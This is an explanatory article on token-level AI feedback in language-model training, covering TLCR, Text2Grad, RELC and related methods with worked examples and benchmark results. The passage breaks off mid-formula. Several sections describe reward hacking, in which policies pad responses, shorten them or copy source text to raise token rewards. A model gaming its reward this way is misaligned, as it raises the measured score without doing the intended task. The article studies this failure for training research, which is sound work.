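# Using AI models to label which tokens and passages of a response are good or bad

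## From comparing responses to labelling tokens

In token-level AI feedback, one model marks the words, passages or steps that make another model's response good or bad, and the marks become rewards for individual tokens in training. A token is the unit of text a language model produces at each step, a word or part of a word. Most AI feedback is coarser. A model picks the better of two complete responses to a prompt, and training then favours everything in that response, including its mistakes, over everything in the other. Marks on tokens can in principle penalise the mistakes themselves, but in practice this depends on how accurate the marks are, and a misplaced mark can do more harm than no mark.

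### Preferences from people and from models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, each token is called an action and the rule that assigns the probabilities is called the policy, so researchers refer to the language model in training as the "policy".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts the policy toward responses that people prefer. The standard recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r$. Its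 training assumes that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88%. In the last stage the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a response-level reward: one number for the whole response.

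*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced human preference labels for harmlessness with AI-generated ones. The researchers showed a model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked it a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a written principle. They then trained a reward model on both these AI preferences and human preferences about helpfulness. The only human input on harm was roughly ten principles and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for harm.

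Unlike that work, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI labels as sources of feedback, using Google's PaLM 2 models. A language model acting as the judge read two responses numbered 1 and 2, and the researchers used its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as a graded preference. They ran every pair in both orders because judges, especially small ones, tended to favour a response for its position. In summarisation, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human feedback. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In the third task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In one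 variant, they also dropped the reward model and used the judge's rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, which worked too. But in all of these experiments, the judge assessed only whole responses.

### How a reward changes the probability of a token

The update itself operates on tokens. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives the form that most current algorithms share:

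$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for the expected reward. The policy gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The gradient of this probability's logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the token turned out than expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a token with zero advantage contributes nothing to the gradient. Credit assignment is the problem of working out what advantage each part of a response should get.

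Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A_t$ and how they limit the update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict at each token the reward still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in that prediction from before the token to after it. PPO limits the update by setting a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value model. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the usual version, which has one reward per response, every token in a response gets this result as its advantage.

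Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without using a reward model or sampling new responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen reference model.

PPO and GRPO often include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from such a reference model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The penalty is used because reward models make mistakes, and an unconstrained policy will find text that exploits them. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

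### A twelve-token answer with one wrong date

Suppose the policy answers a question with "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987 after dividing the city for decades", and count each word as one token. The wall fell in 1989, but the rest is true. A judge that checks the answer as a whole gives it −1. In the basic response-level update in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward minus a baseline multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over tokens, so with a baseline of zero, the −1 multiplies the gradient of each of the twelve tokens' log-probabilities.

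An annotator (a language model that labels parts of a response) could instead give +1 to the words with correct content, 0 to the connecting words and −1 to the date. The table shows each token's advantage under three schemes.

| Token | One score for the response | Correct token labels | Labels with the error misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Berlin | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wall | −1 | +1 | +1 |
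| fell | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| in | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1987 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| after | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| dividing | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| the | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| city | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| for | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| decades | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With correct labels, training lowers the probability of only the date. But the label does not specify the right year, so the probability removed from "1987" goes to the alternatives, mostly to years that were already likely under the policy, and 1988 may become more likely along with 1989.

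The single score is more useful than it looks from the table, because response-level training can find the error by comparing many responses. Suppose the policy writes four answers that differ only in the year. Two have 1989 and get a reward of +1, and two have 1987 and get −1. The average is 0, so GRPO gives the tokens of the correct answers +1 and those of the wrong answers −1. The opening "The Berlin Wall fell in" appears twice with each sign, so its updates cancel, and training makes "1989" more likely and "1987" less likely. Updates to the words after the year cancel only roughly, since those words follow different text. A correct token label finds the error in one response, so token labels mainly reduce the number of samples needed and the noise.

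The table also simplifies by treating each label as the advantage itself. If an algorithm uses the labels as rewards and credits each token with the sum of all rewards from that point on, the wrong date gets −1 plus the three +1 labels that follow it. The total is +2, so the policy becomes more likely to write "1987". PPO's value model can correct this. Suppose it predicts +3 for the rest of the sentence whatever the year, and 0 for the year itself because the policy gets it right half the time. It then predicts +3 both before and after the date, so the advantage of "1987" is −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, the same as its label.

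The last column shows the dangerous case. The annotator has approved the wrong year and marked "decades" as the error, so the update makes a false statement more likely and a true one less likely. The crude score of −1 at least made the wrong year less likely. Precision and recall measure such failures. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are marked correctly, and recall is the share of tokens needing a mark that received one. If only negative marks count, both are zero here. If the annotator had marked both "1987" and "decades", recall would be 100% and precision 50%.

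An annotator's mistakes do more damage when they are consistent than when they are random. If an annotator randomly marks the wrong year, 1987, as correct in one case out of five, the date gets an average label of −0.6, so training still makes it less likely, but more slowly. An annotator that learned the wrong year in its own training labels it +1 every time, and more data makes the policy more confident in the error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback in general as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as having little noise but much bias.

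### Why one score weakens as responses grow

Responses are often much longer than twelve tokens. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives about 500 tokens for a response to an easy mathematics problem and an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a hard competition. Agents that browse, run code and call tools routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes reinforcement learning as teaching a fixed number of bits per episode, however many tokens the episode contains. A final reward that marks the response right or wrong carries at most one bit, and training may have to spread that bit over 23,000 tokens.

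The noise also grows. Each token's update contains the same reward, including the part unrelated to that token, and Zhang shows that the total variance of the gradient rises in proportion to the number of actions that share the reward. For an agent that takes 100 turns, Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem. One score per response still works reasonably well for single-turn reasoning, which Zhang attributes to the small number of decisions that matter there.

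Current systems still train this way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, applies the final reward to every token that its model Composer produces in a chain of work, including the summaries the model writes for itself. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the drawback is that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward.

PPO's value model already gives each token its own advantage, but training an accurate one for sequences of thousands of tokens is notoriously difficult. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, instead measures each part's responsibility by experiment. It stops at points inside a response, samples several continuations from each and averages their rewards. If the average falls sharply between "in" and "1987", the date is responsible, and this finding doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Every point requires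 extra continuations, so the computation grows with the length of the response, as does the need to locate errors within it. An annotator's label takes much less computation, but it is a different kind of evidence. Zhang classes judges' assessments as proxies for credit until someone checks them against a test like VinePPO's.

### Human annotators marked spans first

The idea of rewarding parts of a response predates AI annotators. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked human annotators to mark spans (runs of consecutive tokens) in answers to factual questions that contained irrelevant or repetitive text, or incorrect or unverifiable facts. The annotators also noted whether the answer as a whole left something out. Two annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well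 on whether a sentence contained a false statement or part of a sentence contained something irrelevant, so the researchers used those units.

"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" trained one reward model for each type of error. The models for relevance and facts returned +1 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. PPO received that reward at the segment's last token, whereas ordinary RLHF gives a single score at the end of the response. Labelling one example took about six minutes, the same as comparing four whole responses to the same question.

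The policy trained on these rewards made fewer errors of each type than one trained on whole-response preferences. On completeness, human evaluators preferred its answers in 19.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, they preferred its answers by 30.5% to 24.5%, but over 200 test questions that is about 61 wins to 49, a margin that chance could produce. A separate experiment on toxic text used an automatic toxicity detector instead of human annotators. Scoring each sentence lowered measured toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when each response received a single score.

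Finer rewards did not prevent reward hacking. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward model, the policy copied large amounts of source text, its answers grew about three quarters longer on average, and the completeness score rose sharply. The paper leaves open whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace the human annotators.

### Four ways to get finer feedback from a model

One way to label tokens is to have a model correct the response and then compare the two versions. TLCR takes its token labels from a stronger model's edits in this way. If the correction changes only "1987" to "1989", comparing the texts identifies the faulty token, and the model never has to output the token's position. However, the comparison can't distinguish stylistic changes from corrections of errors.

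The annotator can also write a critique that quotes good and bad passages, and software then finds each quotation in the response and labels its tokens. Text2Grad trains a critic to write such critiques. The software may not find a quotation that differs from the original wording, and an overly long quotation causes correct tokens to be labelled as bad. For example, quoting "fell in 1987" puts a −1 on three tokens when only one is wrong.

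For long chains of reasoning, developers can split the response into steps and ask a model which are faulty, as CAPO does with solutions to mathematical problems. All tokens in a faulty step then share the penalty. Process reward models also score each step instead of only the final answer, but they must first be trained to do so. How much step labels help depends on how finely the response can be divided. The sentence about the Berlin Wall is a single step, so a step label for it is no more precise than a score for the whole response.

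The remaining approach computes a score for every token from a model's internal numbers, without any written marks. In a policy trained with DPO, for instance, the ratio between each token's probability and its probability under the reference model acts as an implicit token score. Grad2Reward instead uses a judge's gradients, which measure how strongly its verdict responds to each token. Ordinary reward models are a poor source of token scores because their training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that most such models' scores halfway through a response were close to chance at picking the better of two responses.

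## TLCR: token labels from a stronger model's edits

*TLCR* (Yoon et al., 2024) introduced Token-Level Continuous Reward, which turns a stronger model's corrections into token rewards. The researchers started from pairs of responses that people had already compared, so GPT-4 only had to find what made the rejected one worse. It read the prompt and both responses, then rewrote the rejected one to fit human preferences better with as few changes as possible. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao et al., 2023) had already used the same labelling rule in FIGA, which trains directly on the edits without reinforcement learning.

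### From an edit to token labels

Software finds the changes using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Tokens the edit deletes or replaces are labeled negative, tokens it puts in are labeled positive, and the rest are neutral. Suppose the rejected response is "The Wall actually fell in 1987" and GPT-4 changes it to "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", with one token per word.

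| Rejected response | Label | Edited response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | neutral | The | neutral |
| | | Berlin | positive |
| Wall | neutral | Wall | neutral |
| actually | negative | | |
| fell | neutral | fell | neutral |
| in | neutral | in | neutral |
| 1987 | negative | 1989 | positive |

The two dates get the right labels, but "actually", which was harmless filler, gets the same negative label as the false date. The alignment also isn't unique. The one in the table uses three operations, but so does one that replaces "Wall" with "Berlin", "actually" with "Wall" and 1987 with 1989. This second alignment would make "Wall" negative in one text and positive in the other.

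### From labels to rewards

GPT-4 takes no part in the reinforcement learning itself. Yoon and colleagues used its edits to train a discriminator, a model that reads the prompt and the response so far and estimates the probability $D$ that the latest token is a positive one. For a token with target $p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log D-(1-p)\log(1-D)$$

where $p$ is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During PPO, each token that the policy writes earns the reward

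$$r = 2D-1$$

which runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when the discriminator leans neither way.

The loss is lowest when $D$ equals the average target over the cases the discriminator can't tell apart. If a share $u$ of those cases is positive and a share $v$ negative, the target of 0.5 for neutral cases makes the average $(1+u-v)/2$, so the reward is $u-v$. A word that GPT-4 added in 30 of 100 such cases, removed in 10 and left alone in 60 would earn 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

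Strictly, the continuous scale measures how consistently GPT-4 edits a token rather than how much the token matters, although Yoon and colleagues describe it as capturing degrees of preference. A trivial misspelling that GPT-4 always corrects would get −1, while a dangerous falsehood that it corrects only half the time would get −0.5.

The discriminator's task is also harder than GPT-4's. It scores new responses without a preferred response for comparison, and it scores each token without the text that follows, so to penalise "1987" it must have learned when the wall fell.

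### Results, and what else could explain them

Both the policy and the discriminator started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The training data came from full-hh-rlhf, which has 112,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Yoon and colleagues used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the discriminator and 40% for PPO. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

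| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.90 |
| Response-level PPO on GPT-4's edits | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
| Response-level PPO on the human preferences | 4.68 |
| TLCR with rewards fixed at +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

The scores are averages over three runs, but the paper doesn't report their spread, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.15-point difference between continuous and fixed rewards is meaningful. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, GPT-4 chose TLCR's answers over response-level PPO's 77% of the time.

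GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged these benchmarks, so a policy trained on its edits might score well just by imitating GPT-4's writing habits. The result of 4.21 in the table counts against this explanation, because that policy learned from the same edits through a response-level reward and did worse than ordinary PPO. There is also evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-4. Five human evaluators compared answers from TLCR, the fine-tuned starting model, response-level PPO and the fixed-reward variant, choosing the best answer to each of 100 prompts. TLCR's answers took 45% of the votes, where equally good models would have taken 25% each. The response-level reward model, which had learned from the human preferences, gave TLCR's responses an average of 4.13, compared with 4.28 for the policy that PPO had trained to maximise that score and 3.04 for the fixed-reward variant.

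So TLCR probably did produce a better policy, but its token labels may not have been accurate. The discriminator agreed with 81.4% of the labels in a test set, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, and no human annotator marked any tokens. The figure therefore measures how well a smaller model learned to predict GPT-4, although Yoon and colleagues take it as a sign that the discriminator reflects human preferences at the level of tokens. The paper also gives no breakdown by label. If GPT-4 left four tokens in five untouched, a discriminator that labeled every token neutral would reach 80%.

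*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the 4.21. The abstract describes annotators editing the responses, but in the experiments Claude 2 made the edits. It saw only the rejected response, so it had to decide for itself what would count as an improvement. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on the edits and had Claude compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Response-level PPO on the edits won 51.2% of comparisons, and token-level rewards raised this to 51.6%, a gain far smaller than the 1.8-point margin of error. Ordinary PPO won 46.5%, a figure the researchers took from an earlier paper.

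In the TLCR experiments, response-level PPO did worse on the edits than on the original preferences, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments it did better on the edits, and token rewards added almost nothing. The two groups used different data, editors and judges, and nobody has run the comparison that would show why their results differ. Poor original pairs may be part of the reason. A reward model trained on Xu and colleagues' original preferences ranked responses correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for one trained on the edits, so almost any cleaner data might have helped.

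### Why one-sided rewards change the length

Token rewards add up over a response, so the policy can raise its total reward without improving the response. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, responses grew longer during training, and when they removed the positive ones instead, responses shrank. In both cases the policy drifted far from the fine-tuned model and its text became much less predictable, which they call reward hacking.

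Both results follow from adding up the token rewards. When rewards are never negative, another sentence can't lower the total and usually raises it. The shortest response is safest when rewards are never positive, because each extra token can lower the total but never raise it. The KL penalty was active throughout and didn't prevent either outcome.

Using both positive and negative rewards weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. Ten tokens of padding that earn 0.1 each still add a full point, so the discriminator has to recognise padding and mark it down. It did so in one published example, where an answer listed the first ten prime numbers and then repeated the list several times. The discriminator scored the first copy as good and the repeats as bad. Other token-level reward models have failed at this. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language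 Model* (2025) shows one that still gave high rewards to the tokens of a sentence when it was repeated.

The neutral target of 0.5 also helps here because it fixes the zero point of the reward. Xu and colleagues trained their reward model to give the edited response a higher average token reward than the original. Adding the same constant to every token's reward raises both averages equally, so their training objective doesn't determine that constant. But in PPO the policy receives the constant once per token, so a positive constant would reward longer responses and a negative one would reward shorter ones.

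Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, limited the positive rewards. They trained their own rewriter, rather than using an outside editor, on preference pairs to turn rejected responses into preferred ones, and then compared the policy's text with what the rewriter would write. Tokens earn +1 only until the two texts first differ. After that, a token earns −1 if it departs from the rewriter's prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so further text can't raise the total. In a dialogue-summary task where 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer of the two, ordinary PPO lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries from an average of about 147 to 164. With the token rewards, they averaged 145.

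### When an edit doesn't show what was wrong

Edits are worst at showing omissions. If a response leaves out a necessary warning, GPT-4 inserts one, and the inserted words are labeled positive. No token in the rejected response is labeled negative, because none of them is at fault. The discriminator can learn to reward warnings, but the policy benefits only if it happens to write one during training. FIGA has an advantage here because it trains the policy to produce the inserted words.

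Omissions are also common. Guo and colleagues had three people check the model's answers to 20 instructions before and after FIGA training. The reviewers judged that 35% of answers lacked detail and 20% were inaccurate before training, compared with 10% and 5% after. With only 20 answers, each percentage represents just a few cases.

Changes of style create the opposite problem, because they mark tokens that had no fault. TLCR's discriminator gave a negative score to "samoosa", which Yoon and colleagues put down to a spelling error, but this is an accepted spelling in South Africa. Even in code, where tests can establish that an edit fixed something, many edits are uninformative. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model repair faulty programs until they passed their tests, and treated the changed lines as the error. After simple rules had removed the obvious junk, they used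 GPT-4o to filter out pairs of programs that differed only in things like formatting, comments or variable names, which cut 84,000 pairs to 59,000.

An edit can also mark the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a solution contains "12 × 3 = 35, and 35 + 10 = 45". The correct version has 36 and 46, so the comparison marks both 35 and 45 as wrong. But 35 + 10 is 45, so training on the second label discourages a valid step.

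Even minimal edits often change many tokens. In FIGA's data, ChatGPT's revisions took an average of 39 operations each, about half of the 76 needed to reach the reference answer. If a response takes the wrong approach from the start, the smallest adequate edit is a rewrite, and its labels are hardly finer than a score for the whole response.

### Penalties did less than imitation

Two methods that came before TLCR give some idea of what the labels contribute to training. One of them, FIGA, raises the log-probability of tokens that ChatGPT added, with weight 1, and lowers that of tokens it removed, with weight 0.5. FIGA averaged 34.9 across several benchmarks, compared with 31.7 for its starting model, Alpaca-7B.

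Guo and colleagues penalised a removed token only if the model had given it a probability above about 55%. They say this threshold targets mistakes that the model makes with confidence. When they penalised every removed token, the average fell to 28.1, below where the model had started. The form of the loss probably matters too, because lowering a log-probability has no natural stopping point and the push is stronger on tokens that are already unlikely. Leaving out the penalties altogether lowered the average only slightly, to 34.2.

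In the same set of experiments, Guo and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to rate how much each word improved the answer. When they used these ratings to choose which tokens to encourage, with no penalties, the average was between 31 and 32, compared with 34.2 for the edits under the same conditions. ChatGPT was evidently better at correcting answers than at rating words, which is some justification for getting the labels from edits, at least with a model from 2023.

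*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) described RLMEC, a method for mathematics and question answering. Claude 2 found the first wrong step in a faulty solution and rewrote the solution with few changes, using the correct solution as a guide. A smaller model learned to do the same. Each token in a new solution then received a reward equal to the probability the smaller model gave it, minus 0.5. The reasoning was that an editing model gives low probability to tokens it would replace. Only negative rewards counted in wrong solutions, down to −0.1, and only positive rewards counted in correct ones, up to 0.5.

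RLMEC also trained the policy to imitate the rewritten solutions, and its own tests suggest that its results depended mostly on this imitation. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with the full method solved 58.2%. It solved 7.4% without imitation but with the token rewards, and 58.6% with imitation alone. On other tasks, the token rewards added about one or two percentage points. Yoon and colleagues criticised RLMEC for depending on imitation. TLCR doesn't use imitation, but it was never tested on mathematics.

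### Edits in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods assume that a few tokens decide whether a response succeeds. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) directly supports this for reasoning. It let a base model write and replaced its token wherever a version trained with reinforcement learning would have chosen a different one. Replacing between 1% and 4% of tokens this way reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random substitutions didn't help.

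Several papers use edit-based labels in DPO. *IterPref* rewards every token of the repaired program but penalises only the changed lines of the faulty one. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it averaged 56.3% across a range of coding tests, compared with 42.7% for a standard variant of DPO. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between a losing response and an edited version of it. *TD-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism therapy, gives extra weight to the differing tokens only in the rejected response.

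The more important change is that researchers began to test whether an edit repairs anything, which TLCR did not do. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times out of 128. They gave the model its own failed solutions, together with reference solutions, and asked it to replace the first wrong step. The model then continued from the replacement 32 times. It reached a correct answer in 1.56% of these attempts, compared with 0.07% when it continued from the original mistake.

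When the model had no reference solution, its corrections raised the success rate to only 0.17%. An editor is far better at finding errors when it knows what a good answer looks like. The human-preferred response in TLCR served the same purpose as a reference solution, but Claude 2 had no such reference in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Yang and colleagues trained the model to write the corrected step, rather than turning the corrections into rewards, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on the correction shows the model what to write instead, while a negative label makes "1987" less likely without specifying 1989. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further. An editor replaces the first stretch of reasoning that breaks an instruction, such as to reason in Chinese. The model continues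 from there, and the editor edits again if necessary. The loss on the corrections covers only the replaced tokens, which average fewer than two per correction.

On a benchmark of such instructions called ReasonIF, Qwen3-32B originally complied 13% of the time. GRPO with a response-level reward raised this to 64%, and training on edits made afresh as the model improved raised it to 97%. Training on a fixed set of edits gave 87%, while training on every token of the same corrected responses gave only 40%. Because the data were identical, this last comparison is unusually clean evidence that knowing where the error lies matters. However, these instructions are an easy case for an editor, since a script can check many of them. The gains carried over unevenly to kinds of instruction that were absent from training, where the fixed edits gave 68% and the fresh ones 34%.

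*Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of aligning two texts because its teacher model never writes out an edit. The method is for models that solve geometry problems from diagrams. The teacher receives a wrong solution, the correct one, a description of the diagram and an instruction to fix the errors with the smallest possible changes. The researchers then take the probability the teacher gives to each token of the wrong solution, and train the student on a token only if this probability is lower than the student's own. RLMEC had used an editor's probabilities in a similar way, but it had to train the editor first.

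The instruction to edit made the marks far more selective. In one example, a teacher given the description of the diagram but not the instruction disfavoured 224 of 515 tokens, many of them in correct passages. With the instruction, the teacher marked the phrase that misidentified the hypotenuse. Across training, about 2% of the tokens in wrong solutions kept a mark. A 2-billion-parameter student's score on the Geometry3K test rose from 32% to 55% with a larger model as teacher, and to 50% with a frozen copy of itself as teacher. GRPO alone reached 45%. The teacher always had the verified solution, so the result doesn't extend to tasks without a known correct answer.

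## Text2Grad: a critic that quotes good and bad passages

Labels taken from an edit mark where the text changed, but they don't distinguish fixing a false date from dropping a filler word. A critique can be more selective because the annotator quotes only the passages its explanation refers to. Text2Grad is the fullest version of this idea, and two methods from 2024 had already tried parts of it.

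### Two forerunners from 2024

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, presented RELC, short for Rewards from Language model Critique. It keeps the ordinary response-level reward and adds an annotator's marks to it. The annotator reads a description of the task, three worked examples and the policy's text, and then lists the shortest spans that show, for instance, positive or negative sentiment. The reward at token $t$ is

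$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{ex}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{in}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{ex}}$ is the response-level reward, which arrives only at the last token, and $r_t^{\text{in}}$ is +1 in a positive span, −1 in a negative one and 0 elsewhere. For sentiment, the researchers set $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.2. If a response scores −2 overall and contains the phrase "quite boring", each of those two words costs 0.2 on the spot and the −2 follows at the end.

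In one set of experiments, Llama 2 7B served as both policy and annotator. After ordinary PPO, 12.5% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Adding the annotator's marks reduced this to 3.7%. Cao and colleagues also ran a control that most later papers lack, rewarding randomly chosen tokens in about the same proportion as the annotator had marked. Learning did not improve, so the gain came from where the annotator placed its marks and not from extra rewards alone.

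The results on summaries are harder to interpret. A reward model trained on human preferences gave RELC's summaries 3.88 on average, against 3.25 for PPO's, and five human raters also scored them higher for coverage, coherence and factuality. But ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order, fell from 22.1 to 20.2. When the researchers used a ROUGE score as the response-level reward, the annotator's marks didn't significantly improve that score. This makes sense, because an annotator can only locate the causes of a reward it can judge, and this one never saw the reference summary, so it couldn't tell which words would match.

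*Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labelled every word instead of selected passages. Its policy reads a person's search history and suggests the next queries. Llama 3 70B gave each word of a suggestion 2 if it was relevant to the history and 1 if it was not. Separators such as commas got 0. The model then scored the whole suggestion. It scored words rather than tokens because models divide text into tokens differently. For example, one tokeniser splits "relevant" into "re" and "levant", and another splits it into "relev" and "ant". Software copies each word's score to its tokens, so the same labels work for any policy.

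A smaller reward model learned these labels, with a second term in its loss that pulled the average token reward toward the score for the whole suggestion. But by the paper's formulas an irrelevant word still earns 1, so the policy can raise its total by writing more, as in the TLCR experiments without negative rewards. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied each reward by a length penalty:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(l-s)-6}}$$

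Here $l$ is the token's position and $s$ is a suggested length. With $\alpha = 1$, a token six places past the suggested length gets half its reward, and one twelve places past it gets almost none. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward halves only at twelve places past the suggested length, and in the experiments the policy still wrote too much.

On public search logs, the trained policy's suggested queries were relevant in 50.0% of cases, compared with 47.7% for response-level PPO. On data from a commercial search engine, the gain was between 2 and 4 percentage points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also judged relevance in these tests, so the gains mainly show that the policy learned the annotator's idea of relevance. The tests did not measure whether people found the queries more useful, although Ouyang and colleagues say the model went into real use.

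### From a critique to token rewards

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group at Microsoft, combined RELC's critique with a trained reward model. The group presented the work at ICLR in 2026.

The labels come from GPT-4o. For a summary of a Reddit post, the prompt first has GPT-4o work through questions about the post's key points and what the summary omits or gets wrong. GPT-4o then writes a one-paragraph critique and quotes up to two good phrases and up to two poor ones, each of which the critique must support. For code, the prompt also includes whether the program passed its unit tests and, if not, which test failed and the error. Labelling all three datasets cost about $73.

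A critic that labels a response by quoting it can't quote what the response leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary omits a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. GPT-4o instead marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The prompt allows this because it counts a phrase as poor if removing it could make room for something more important. Training will then steer the policy away from those two phrases, but the marks contain nothing about rejection. TLCR's edits did label the missing words as positive.

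Software next searches the response for each quotation, character by character. It records where the quotation starts and ends and converts that span into the policy's own tokens, which handles differences between tokenisers without having to match words. Where a quotation's edge doesn't line up with a token boundary, the affected tokens get zero. For code, 0.9% of quotations don't match the response at all, compared with 1.3% for summaries and 2.5% for UltraFeedback, a set of general questions and answers. Wang and colleagues removed these or had the response annotated again.

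The check confirms only that the quoted text appears in the response. Poor spans in summaries averaged seven tokens, so a quotation can include several correct words around one mistake. A quotation can also match more than one place. In one of the paper's example programs, the line `return 'No'` appears four times, so quoting that line alone would match all four.

Asking GPT-4o about every response during training would be slow, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to produce the same critiques and quotations. This reward model writes a critique and then lists the good and poor spans, rather than outputting a score. Software then assigns a reward of +1 to tokens in good spans, −1 to tokens in poor spans and 0 to the rest. For code, the model's task is harder than GPT-4o's was because it receives the problem and the program but not the test results. Using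 it makes each PPO training step take 9% to 11% longer.

Text2Grad never shows the policy the critique. Wang and colleagues call their update a "natural language gradient" but explain that they do not differentiate through the text, and the critique affects training only through the passages it marks as good or bad. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (ICML 2026) instead builds text feedback into multi-turn training.

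By the paper's definition, each mark multiplies the gradient of its own token and leaves unmarked tokens alone. The PPO training is less local than this. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

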